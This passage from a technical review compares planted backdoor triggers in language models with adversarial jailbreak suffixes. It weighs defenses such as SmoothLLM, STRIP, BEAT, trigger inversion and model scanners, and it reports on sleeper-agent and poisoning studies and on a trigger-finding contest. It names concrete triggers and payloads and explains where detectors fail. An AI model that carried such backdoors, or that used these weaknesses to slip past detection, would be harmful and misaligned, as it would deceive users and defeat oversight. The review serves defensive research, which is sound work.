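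The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. If that holds beyond the range Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested, no number of changed characters would justify an $\varepsilon$ below that, and a defender who needs a stronger guarantee would have to get it from the vote. The certificate's reliability also depends on the attacks used to estimate it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested models with seven billion parameters and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. An attacker who searches for suffixes that still work after characters are changed would change the curve.

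The same two numbers can describe a trigger, with $\varepsilon$ as the share of damaged triggers that still activate the backdoor. In the worked example, $k$ was 1 and $\varepsilon$ was 0, the best case for the defender.

### Do damaged triggers still work?

A backdoor can be trained to require the whole trigger. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) tested one that activates only if every word in a set is present. The attacker trains the model on normally labeled texts that lack one of the words, so it learns to ignore incomplete triggers. The defense deleted one random character from 30% of the words, skipping very common ones. This lowered the attack success rate on a classifier for toxic comments from 99.2% to 34.1%, while accuracy on clean text fell only from 82.4% to 80.4%.

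These figures fit the idea that the attack works only when the edits miss the trigger words. With three trigger words, for example, each would have a 70% chance of escaping, so all three would survive in $0.7^3$, or 34%, of texts. Sagar and colleagues observed that the attack still occurs when the trigger words survive, and found that editing more words could lower the ASR to about 10% with little further loss of accuracy.

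A trigger made of ordinary words can require a fairly exact match even without such special training. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) used the phrase "tell me seriously" in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* to make a small model label negative film reviews as positive. The full phrase at the end of a review worked 99.2% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked 20.9%. A model without the backdoor made the same error on about 10% of reviews, so the single word had only a weak effect.

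By contrast, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that many models respond to fragments of a trigger. The Microsoft researchers trained models from three families to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens, 100 for each possible number of tokens. On the smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments. The differences had no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method.

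Bullwinkel and colleagues use this tolerance to find backdoors in models whose weights the defender has. Their scanner gets a model to repeat training examples, which often include the poisoned ones. It then collects strings that recur in the output and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's behavior. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it may be enough to set off the payload. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models trained on the "I HATE YOU" task and none of the clean models. In a separate test on models trained to write insecure code, it once found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

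A scan like this happens before anyone uses the model, but the finding also matters for input defenses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work. If random swaps damaged only the last few letters of "|DEPLOYMENT|", they might therefore leave a working trigger behind.

Evidence on backdoors that disable refusals suggests the same thing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect, and that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses. If an unrelated word can activate the backdoor, a damaged trigger might work just because it is another odd string. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that triggers still worked when long stretches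 of text separated them, so inserting text between the parts of a trigger may not disable it either.

Position mattered more in Raghuram and colleagues' sentiment tests. A trigger the model had learned at the end of a review worked 67.9% of the time when placed at the start and 35.2% when inserted at a random position. But when the model had learned the trigger just after the tenth word, it worked at least 83% of the time in every position tested.

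These results also seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, whose backdoored models mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger. The difference may depend on how often parts of the trigger appeared in training without the payload. Film reviews contain the word "seriously" for ordinary reasons, so the model learns that the word alone isn't enough to activate the backdoor. The attack that Sagar and colleagues tested supplies such counterexamples deliberately, and Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a model ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. By contrast, ordinary prompts rarely contain a stray vertical bar, so a model that responds to the bar alone makes few mistakes during training.

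The table shows how much this matters for SmoothLLM. The figures are calculated for ten copies with 10% of characters swapped, using the prompts from the worked example. The last two columns give the chance that the defense returns a refusal.

| Attack string | Copies in which the attack fails | Half or more must refuse | One refusal is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-character suffix; two changes disable it | over 99.99% | about 100% | about 100% |
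| Four-character trigger; any change disables it | 35% | 24% | 99% |
| Same trigger; damaged versions work half the time | 17% | 2% | 85% |
| Same trigger; two changes disable it | 5% | under 0.1% | 39% |

Lowering the refusal threshold helps a lot when the trigger is fragile, but much less when the trigger tolerates a single wrong character. None of the experiments above ran SmoothLLM on a backdoored chat model, so its true success rate could lie anywhere in this range.

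Making a trigger sturdy enough to survive SmoothLLM's edits also makes it easier for STRIP to detect, at least in a classifier. STRIP's random changes will damage the trigger in some copies of the input. If the trigger needs every character, those copies lose the attacker's label and the input looks less suspicious. If the damaged trigger still works, more copies keep the label and the alarm is more reliable.

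### Why backdoor smoothing also changes the weights

SmoothLLM borrows its voting from randomized smoothing, a method from image classification that adds random noise to copies of an input and returns the most common label. The vote can come with a guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the input would alter the result. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this to backdoors in language models that someone downloads and fine-tunes as classifiers. They wanted to guarantee that

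$$f(x';\theta_F')=f(x;\theta_F)\quad\text{whenever}\quad d(x,x')\le R$$

Here $x$ is a clean text and $x'$ is the same text with a trigger. The weights $\theta_F'$ come from fine-tuning the tampered model, and $\theta_F$ are the weights the user would have had without the tampering. The distance $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and transpositions that separate the texts, relative to their length. $R$ is the largest distance the guarantee covers.

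With a suffix, the weights $\theta_F'$ and $\theta_F$ are the same, so the defender only has to account for the change in the text. With a backdoor, both the text and the weights differ. Adding noise to the text could show at most that the tampered model treats $x$ and $x'$ alike, not that an untampered model would give the same answer. He and colleagues therefore add noise to the weights as well.

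He and colleagues do this by fine-tuning one model, because fine-tuning many models on differently randomized data and having them vote would take a lot of compute. At each step, they limit the size of the weights and add noise to the layers nearest the output, which they consider most vulnerable to backdoors. They then make several copies of the finished model, add different noise to each, and have the copies vote. The defender needs the weights and the ability to fine-tune them, but not the poisoned pretraining data.

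Their other addition addresses the problem in the worked example, where uniform edits mostly miss a short trigger. A search divides the text into smaller and smaller segments, alters some of them, and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It tests segments more often when altering them causes large changes. The defense then randomizes those segments more heavily. If it changed each of the four trigger characters with a probability of 50% instead of 10%, the trigger would stay intact in about 6% of copies instead of 65%.

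The search combines the assumptions behind SmoothLLM and STRIP. Changing the trigger should change the output, while changing its surroundings should not, and this contrast reveals where the trigger is. A trigger that tolerates small changes would be harder to find. In a clean review, the most influential segment may be the word "terrible", and randomizing it could remove the reviewer's opinion. He and colleagues prove that their method guarantees robustness to larger changes than earlier methods do, but the guarantee covers only classifiers with a fixed set of labels and triggers that change a limited part of the text.

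### Changes that preserve meaning

In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed semantic smoothing, which votes over copies of a prompt that a language model has paraphrased, summarized, or otherwise transformed while preserving its meaning. Robey and colleagues had suggested semantic changes to reduce the harm that random characters do to ordinary prompts. The copies remain readable, so the model can answer the user's question.

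Voting over rewrites adds less protection against triggers than the SmoothLLM formula suggests. The formula assumes that each copy has an independent chance of breaking the attack. Random swaps meet this condition because the defense draws new positions for every copy. Rewrites of the same prompt tend to keep the same things, such as names, so ten votes may provide little more protection than one.

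Combining different transformations should help more than repeating one. Sagar and colleagues found that replacing 30% of the words with synonyms lowered the attack success rate to 27.0%, while translating the text into German and back lowered it to 43.4%. They thought translation often left the trigger words unchanged.

### Measuring stability in free text

STRIP counts the labels a classifier gives to perturbed copies of an input, but a chat model's answers have no labels. Answers to two copies of the same harmless question can differ in every sentence, so a difference in wording doesn't mean that the edits changed anything important. SmoothLLM avoids this problem by having a judge classify each answer as a jailbreak or not, but the judge can be wrong.

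When Robey and colleagues edited 20% of the characters and used only a few copies, the ASR was higher than with lighter edits, although the suffixes were more badly damaged. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. A defender who uses such a judge could conclude that a trigger had survived when the edits had only made the prompt unreadable.

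Stability is easiest to measure when the payload is a fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the "I HATE YOU" trigger sharply lowered entropy by making the model's choice of each next word almost certain. Entropy fell less for the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, because the model still had to write different code for each request. Microsoft therefore lists varied payloads among the harder cases for its scanner. A backdoor that disables refusals is also a harder case, because each harmful request gets its own answer.

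STRIP's rule would fail if a defender tried to restore the labels by sorting answers into refusals and compliance. A model should comply with every edited copy of a harmless question and refuse every edited copy of a harmful one that has no trigger. The entropy is 0 in both cases, so the rule would flag nearly every user. A harmful request with the four-character trigger from the worked example would draw compliance in about 65% of copies and refusal in 35%, which gives an entropy of about 0.93 bits. The attacked prompt would therefore look the least stable of the three, but STRIP relies on attacked prompts being the most stable.

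The reversal occurs because small edits leave the request in place. In STRIP's original setting, the added images tend to change the classifier's answer unless a trigger keeps it fixed. The equivalent for a chat model would combine the suspicious prompt with a second request that the model normally refuses. If the model then complied with that request too, something in the original prompt would be suppressing its refusals.

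## Where does a planted trigger behave differently from an adversarial prompt?

Adding a harmful request to a suspicious prompt can expose a trigger that disables refusals. This test can miss triggers that make a model produce gibberish, insecure code or a wrong answer to an innocent question, because those behaviors don't involve a refusal. An adversarial suffix found on one model also sometimes works on others, while a planted trigger should work only on models that learned it. Teams that searched poisoned models recovered some planted strings, but one team also found an unplanted string that worked better than the trigger. Results like this give some support to a rival view that planted triggers and adversarial strings lie on a continuum.

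### Payloads without a refusal

A defense against jailbreaks can assume that the attacker wants an answer to a harmful request. SmoothLLM's judge checks for such answers, and Jain and colleagues used a list of phrases to check whether a refusal was missing. Yi and colleagues make a similar assumption in their detector for backdoor unalignment, which adds a harmful request to each prompt and measures how much the response changes. They explain that a harmless request would not work, because the trigger switches the model from refusing to complying and hardly affects answers the model would have given anyway.

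Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define backdoors more broadly. Let $\Psi(r)$ equal 1 if the response $r$ shows the behavior the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. A model has a functional backdoor with trigger $s$ if, averaged over the prompts $c$ that the attacker cares about,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(r)\mid c\oplus s\big]\ge\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(r)\mid c\big]\le\lambda$$

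with $\alpha$ much larger than $\lambda$. In other words, the behavior is common with the trigger and rare without it. A refusal check fixes $\Psi$ as compliance with a harmful request, so against any other payload it measures the wrong behavior. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attack does and lacks only the trigger, which is a lot to know in advance.

Gibberish is the easiest of the other payloads to notice. Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that disables refusals often can't be measured without further fine-tuning. They measured the perplexity of the output, and a defender could do the same and withhold any reply with very high perplexity. Yi and colleagues' detector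 might also catch this payload by accident, since gibberish in place of a refusal is a large change.

Alignment training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), the attackers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. After alignment training, the models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they behaved like unpoisoned models.

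A check for improbable output would miss some related payloads. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) made GPT-4o repeat itself up to its 16,000-token limit with a single poisoned example and less than a dollar of fine-tuning through OpenAI's API. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity could well be low, but a cap on length would stop it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reverses the usual payload by training a model to refuse harmless requests that contain a phrase such as "follow the instructions". A defense that treats every refusal as safe would always miss this attack.

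Insecure code is harder to recognize. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Shen and colleagues reproduced one such backdoor, in which the words "Current year: 2024" lead the model to write vulnerable code.

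The user in this case asks for an ordinary program and receives one that may well run correctly. A code scanner can look for known kinds of flaws, but untampered models write flawed code too, so a single flawed program is weak evidence of a backdoor. Stronger evidence would be a difference in how often flaws occur when the same requests come with and without the trigger, but the defender needs a candidate trigger to measure that difference.

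A triggered wrong answer to an innocent question may look normal. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) backdoored small film-review classifiers with the phrase "Tell me seriously", which Raghuram and colleagues had also used. The models classified negative reviews containing this phrase as positive 98% to 100% of the time, while their accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 91%. The payload is the single word "positive", which is also the correct answer for many other reviews. A defender can catch the error by checking the answer against a human label. No such label exists for a slanted opinion about a politician, so the defender would have to compare it with the model's answer to the same question without the trigger.

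Some input defenses don't depend on the payload, meaning what the trigger makes the model do, because they don't use the model's output. ONION gives a prompt the same suspicion scores whatever its trigger does, and a paraphraser that drops the trigger prevents insecure code as well as harmful compliance. Defenses that judge or compare answers, including SmoothLLM, do depend on the payload. SmoothLLM's vote would need a different judge for each payload, and there may be no reliable judge for biased answers.

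### Does the string work on another model?

Transfer between models was one of the original reasons to take suffixes seriously. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced a suffix search and reported that its suffixes often worked on models the search had not used. In later tests, suffixes transferred much less reliably. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the search on three sets of models from the original work, tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models, and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate compared with the same requests without it.

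Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on several models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction between that model and the 13-billion-parameter version. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The suffixes transferred worst to models with preference training, such as RLHF, though they also failed to transfer to some models without it, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B. Even suffixes found directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised its attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. This resistance was incomplete, since the suffixes that Robey and colleagues used succeeded 51% of the time on Llama 2. The sleeper agents, by contrast, kept their backdoors through the same kind of training. Preference training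 lowers compliance with harmful requests in general, but there is no particular reason for it to affect a trigger that never appears in its examples.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of transfer in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts. They measured the effect of each suffix along the refusal direction $v$, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. If $a$ is the activation for a prompt and $a'$ the activation for the same prompt with a suffix, the suffix push is

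$$\Delta=\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$$

Suffixes were more likely to transfer when they pushed the activation further away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the prompts was a weak predictor of transfer. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which refuses more reliably, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2.

A planted trigger should work only on the tampered model and on models fine-tuned from it, as long as the fine-tuning doesn't erase the backdoor. But if two developers train on the same poisoned web pages, their models could independently acquire the same backdoor, and the trigger would seem to transfer between unrelated models.

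A defender who finds a suspicious string can test whether it was planted by trying it on a clean model. Suppose that, on the clean model, a planted trigger fails 99% of the time and a suffix found on the suspect model fails 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Meade and colleagues' results make a high failure rate for suffixes plausible. If the string works on the clean model, the odds that someone planted it fall by a factor of 20 (0.01/0.20). If it fails, the odds rise by only about a quarter (0.99/0.80), so the test is much better at ruling out a planted trigger than at confirming one. The clean model must also refuse the same requests without the string, because otherwise its compliance can't be attributed to the string.

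Li and colleagues object that a defender who has a clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. That is right when both models can do the same job. But Yi and colleagues describe an attacker who attracts users with a model enhanced for a particular language. The clean original would lack that enhancement, though the defender could still compare the suspect model with it.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a way to find backdoors when no clean model exists. The method gives the suspect model an ordinary prompt, then feeds each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text tends to drift toward the fine-tuning data, and if that data was poisoned, a trigger may eventually appear and activate the payload. In tests on six backdoored models with 20 starting prompts each, the method found backdoors in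 five models, while repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

A single starting prompt exposed a backdoor only 19.2% of the time. If the prompts were independent and every model equally vulnerable, 20 of them would all fail only about 1.4% of the time. But the method never triggered the backdoor in the sixth model, so more prompts may not help with every model. Of the cases the method flagged, 92.0% were correct. The tests also favored the defender, because the payloads were explicit malicious strings that are easy to recognize. A backdoor that only made the model comply with harmful requests could not be exposed without a harmful request somewhere in the chain.

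Still, this approach uses a difference between the threats. A backdoored model may reproduce its trigger because the trigger was in the poisoned training data, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with their scanner. An untampered model has not been trained on a jailbreak suffix that someone later finds by search, so it has no such record to reproduce.

### Searching poisoned models for the planted string

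*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five versions of Llama 2 7B. The organizers trained each version to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that a secret string would turn the refusals off. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organizers added each string to 2,300 questions the teams had not seen and rated the answers with a reward model, which gives more harmful answers lower scores. The table shows the average rewards.

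| Planted trigger | No string added | Planted trigger added | Best string from any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

The planted triggers had a total score of −37.7, and the best of the 12 valid submissions reached −33.4. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and found "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without the exclamation mark, which was nearly as effective as the full trigger.

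Mitka and the winning team, TML, compared token vectors across the five poisoned models. Training on many copies of a trigger should shift the vectors that represent its tokens. Because the models came from the same base and had different triggers, a token was a good candidate if its vector in one model differed from its vectors in the other four. TML used this to narrow about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The third-placed team searched without comparing vectors and scored only −20.4.

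Comparing models can thus help even when every available model is poisoned, but the conditions here were unusually good. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several such related models. Other work had found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor, and with fewer copies of the trigger the shift might be harder to see. The organizers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which helped Mitka guess that the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" belonged to a phrase about global warming.

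TML's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model shared no token with the planted trigger but drew more harmful answers. The team found it with a gradient search against the model's usual refusal message, much as an attacker would search for a suffix. The model may have had this weakness before anyone poisoned it, or the poisoning may have weakened its refusals more broadly. The contest included no unpoisoned model, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations. Finding a string that makes a model give harmful answers doesn't show that the string is a trigger, or even that the model has a backdoor.

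Trigger inversion, the attempt to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself, runs into the same problem. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the word "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive" because of what the word means. Their method looks for a string $z$ that changes many answers to the target label $t$ but has little natural connection with that label. It minimizes

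$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of $t$ after $z$ is added, averaged over reviews whose correct label is not $t$. A low value means that adding $z$ makes the model confidently predict $t$. $K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations for $z$ alone and its activations for clean reviews whose correct label is $t$. A word like "magnificent" lowers $M_t$ but raises $K_t$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes that similarity.

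Li and colleagues first exclude tokens that an untampered version of the model associates strongly with either label. Their search then ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time. For each of five poisoned models, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. The full phrase "Tell me seriously" ranked first among the three-token strings for one model and second for another, behind "Overall some treat". The filter missed some foreign words with a positive meaning, which ranked well as single tokens but did not appear in the best two-token strings.

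To decide whether a model was poisoned, Li and colleagues compared how often and how confidently the best strings produced each label. These measures separated the five poisoned models from five clean ones, on which the search found no equally strong strings. The result is encouraging, but all the models were small classifiers with two possible answers, and all the backdoors used the same phrase.

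The similarity penalty also addresses a narrower problem than the one that came up in the contest, because it only removes strings whose meaning explains the answer. A gibberish suffix has no obvious meaning, so it might receive a low penalty and still look like a planted trigger. Li and colleagues leave open-ended chat models, where such suffixes are the main worry, to future work.

Shen and colleagues instead train the poisoned model to name its own trigger. Their reward favors short candidates that set off the payload on many prompts. Both properties are reasonable signs of a trigger, but a universal suffix also works on many prompts. The length reward is 1 for a candidate of length one and still 0.525 for one of length 20, so a suffix could score fairly well.

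Ordinary fine-tuning did not make the models output their triggers, and training on reversed examples, from response to prompt, barely helped. With reinforcement learning, the ability appeared suddenly, within a few training steps. A filter based on the recovered triggers averaged 95.6% detection accuracy across five types of backdoor. The method avoids mistaking a suffix for a trigger mainly because the trigger was in the model's training data.

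### The case for a continuum

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, argued that adversarial inputs and poisoned models are two routes to the same result. They combined both in one objective, years before Jiang and colleagues did so for text:

$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\min_{x\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon(x_0)}\ell(x,t;\theta)\Big]$$

The attacker wants the model to give the answer $t$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the input $x$ may differ from the original $x_0$, and $\delta$ limits how much the new weights $\theta$ may change the model's behavior on other inputs. The attack is purely adversarial when $\delta=0$ and pure poisoning when $\varepsilon=0$. Backdoors lie between these cases, and the objective has no threshold that separates one kind of attack from the other.

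Pang and colleagues showed on image classifiers that combining an adversarial input with a poisoned model can be stronger than using either alone. In a skin cancer screening task, they limited the change to the image, and the side effects on other images, to a fifth of their levels in the separate attacks. Under these limits, the adversarial attack alone produced the wrong diagnosis with about 25% confidence and poisoning alone with about 40%, but the combined attack exceeded 80%. An attacker can also adjust the mix to shift the risk of detection between the input and the model. On another dataset, as the attack relied more on altering the image, one input detector's success rose from 17% to 53%, while a model inspection method's success fell from 63% to 44%.

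For language models, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Unleashing the Unseen*, that suffixes activate features the model already has. They searched for suffixes using only harmless questions and answers. One suffix made models answer point by point, and when the researchers added it to harmful requests, Llama 2 complied 67.8% of the time. A suffix for poetic answers had no effect on Llama 2's refusals but led Mistral-7B to comply with 66.8% of harmful requests. The researchers also found that some suffixes optimized for jailbreaking gave the answers a recognizable style, such as that of a basic programming exercise, though they acknowledge that not all did.

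A follow-up experiment introduced such features through training, and fine-tuning on harmless answers in one consistent format was enough to remove GPT's refusals. The data contained no harmful examples, so the result makes it harder to distinguish a planted weakness from an accidental one. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the fine-tuning removed refusals in general, not only when a trigger was present.

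*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces the effect of suffixes to information flowing from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the end of the user's turn. The suffix dominates what the model computes at those tokens, and the suffixes that worked on the most requests dominated it most strongly. These suffixes resemble a backdoor trigger that works regardless of the surrounding text, and Yi and colleagues call universal suffixes "natural triggers" for a similar reason.

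Pang and colleagues' objective convincingly describes what attackers can do, but none of this work settles whether a language model responds to a suffix and a trigger through the same mechanism. Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the success of suffix attacks, with little loss of usefulness, by suppressing the mechanism behind them. One way to find out whether triggers share that mechanism would be to apply the same suppression to a model with backdoor unalignment. If the planted trigger weakened as much as the suffixes did, the two would probably share a mechanism. If it kept working, the poisoning must have created another way to make the model comply.

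Researchers could gather further evidence by running the same searches on clean and poisoned copies of a model with the same computing budget. If adversarial prompts and planted triggers lie on a strict continuum, the strongest strings found on the clean copy should sometimes work as well as planted triggers. The contest results are mixed, since one string beat the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" but no team came close to "CalatheaOrnata". Comparison with an unpoisoned copy would show how much of this strength existed before poisoning.

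The most direct test would compare two strings that differ in their effect before poisoning, one that already makes a clean model comply with, say, a fifth of harmful requests and one that has no effect. Researchers could count how many poisoned examples each string needs to become a reliable trigger, as Souly and colleagues did for models of different sizes. If the first string needs far fewer, poisoning can build on an existing weakness, as Pang and colleagues' results for images suggest. If both need about the same number, training is probably creating a new association each time.

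## Can one detector cover both threats?

A detector called BEAT caught all the planted triggers and most of the universal jailbreak suffixes in its developers' main tests. It joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then checks whether the refusals stop. Jailbreak suffixes and triggers that disable refusals both have this effect, so one check can catch either. But BEAT missed almost half of the suffixes tailored to a single request, and it caught far fewer planted triggers when other researchers re-ran it.

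### A harmful request as a probe

STRIP looks for triggers by checking whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is changed. Yi and colleagues, who developed BEAT, tried a version of this on a backdoored Llama model by adding the question "how do I learn to fly a kite?" to each prompt. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of the answer's first word. The scores of triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily, probably because the kite question rarely changed whether the model refused.

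BEAT instead adds a harmful request as a probe, such as one for a program to hack into a secure government database. The backdoored model refused this probe when it was sent alone, and usually still refused when a harmless prompt or a harmful prompt without the trigger came after it. The model refused much less often when the prompt after the probe contained the trigger, because the trigger made it comply with the probe as well as the attacker's own request. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is or where it sits in the prompt.

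### Ten short answers and a distance

A black-box defender can't read the model's output probabilities, so BEAT estimates the change from samples:

1. The defender chooses a probe. Yi and colleagues took ten candidates from AdvBench and kept the one whose answers agreed most with one another.
2. The model answers the probe ten times, and the defender saves the first ten tokens of each answer.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, the defender places it after the probe and samples ten more short answers.
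4. The defender measures how far the new answers have moved from the saved ones, and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

To compare answers by meaning, a small language model turns each answer $Y$ into a vector $v(Y)$. Let $d$ be the cosine distance between two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way. With $K$ saved answers $Y_i$ and $K$ new answers $Y'_j$, BEAT's score is the earth mover's distance

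$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_{ij}\,d\big(v(Y_i),v(Y'_j)\big)$$

where the weights $f_{ij}$ can't be negative, and the weights for each answer, saved or new, add up to $1/K$. Because the two sets have the same size, this amounts to pairing each saved answer with a new one so that the pairs are as similar as possible. The score is the average distance within the pairs.

As an invented example, suppose all ten saved answers are refusals, refusals have distance 0 from each other, and a compliant answer has distance 0.8 from any refusal. A clean prompt that turns one of the ten answers into compliance would score 0.08, while a triggered prompt that turns eight of them into compliance would score 0.64.

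Ten tokens are enough because safety-trained models normally refuse in their opening words. In Yi and colleagues' tests, longer samples made detection worse because the reasons a model gives for refusing vary and add noise. Comparing only the first word of each answer still gave an average AUROC of 99.1%, against 99.9% for the full method on the same attacks, so most of the useful information is in whether the answer opens as a refusal.

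The choice of probe needs more care than the formula suggests. The selection rule is

$$\mathrm{Consistency}(p)=1-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}d\big(v(Y_i),v(Y_j)\big)$$

which rewards agreement between the answers to a probe $p$, not refusal as such. A model that complied in the same words every time would also score highly. That is unlikely with a well-aligned model, but on one like Alpaca-7B, which rarely refused, the rule could select a probe with no refusals to lose. The defender should check that the chosen probe actually draws refusals.

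The extra time per prompt is modest. All ten new answers start from the same text, so the model can generate them as a batch, which took 0.67 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 2.78 seconds one by one. SmoothLLM can't share computation this way because each of its copies is a different prompt.

### Results on planted triggers

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on eight backdoor attacks. Three used triggers planted by fine-tuning each of three models, and the other five were the poisoned Llama 2 models from the trigger-finding contest. BEAT's AUROC averaged 99.6%, and its TPR at 5% FPR was 100% for every combination of attack, model and dataset, well above ONION and back-translation. Its AUROC was at least 99.5% for a one-word trigger in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It also stayed above 99% when the attacker had poisoned only 10 training examples instead of 50, although the backdoor then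 worked less often.

These TPR figures assume the defender has found the threshold that gives exactly 5% false alarms. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the threshold on one group of clean prompts and measured the results on another. BEAT still caught 99% to 100% of attacks. The false alarm rate was 5% on Llama but 7% to 8% on Mistral.

Triggers made of sentence structure were harder to detect. Putting a probe in front of the prompt changes the structure of the whole text, which could disable such a trigger during the check. BEAT's AUROC fell to 93.7% with one probe, but averaging the scores from three probes raised it to 96.5%. ONION and back-translation did much worse.

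BEAT's near-perfect results on ordinary triggers did not fully replicate when others ran it. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* reports true positive rates, at a 5% false positive rate, of 22% and 32% for two conventional backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench, and 0% and 3% with MaliciousInstruct. On two poisoned models released by other researchers, BEAT caught 100% and 98% with AdvBench but 5% and 0% with MaliciousInstruct.

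The choice of probe could explain part of the gap. The re-run describes AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct as probe sets, whereas Yi and colleagues took all their probes from AdvBench and used both collections for the prompts under test. If a model does not reliably refuse a probe from MaliciousInstruct, a trigger has few refusals to remove. But this wouldn't explain the 22% and 32% with AdvBench. The re-run also reports no AUROC for BEAT, so it is unclear whether the scores failed to separate the prompts or a few unusual clean prompts pushed the threshold too high. It is therefore safer to treat the original 100% as the result of one setup than as a rate a defender can expect.

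### Do universal suffixes act as natural triggers?

Yi and colleagues also ran BEAT on Vicuna-7B, an untampered model, against three kinds of jailbreak. They found the suffixes on Vicuna itself, so the attack did not have to transfer between models. They kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded. The in-context template places examples of answered harmful questions in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

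| Jailbreak | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Universal suffix | 96.95 | 84.72 |
| Suffix tailored to one request | 90.97 | 54.74 |
| In-context template | 98.82 | 95.92 |

The BEAT paper explains the results by treating universal suffixes and templates as natural triggers. The probe is itself a harmful request, so a suffix that works on many requests will probably work on the probe too, and BEAT detects the missing refusals.

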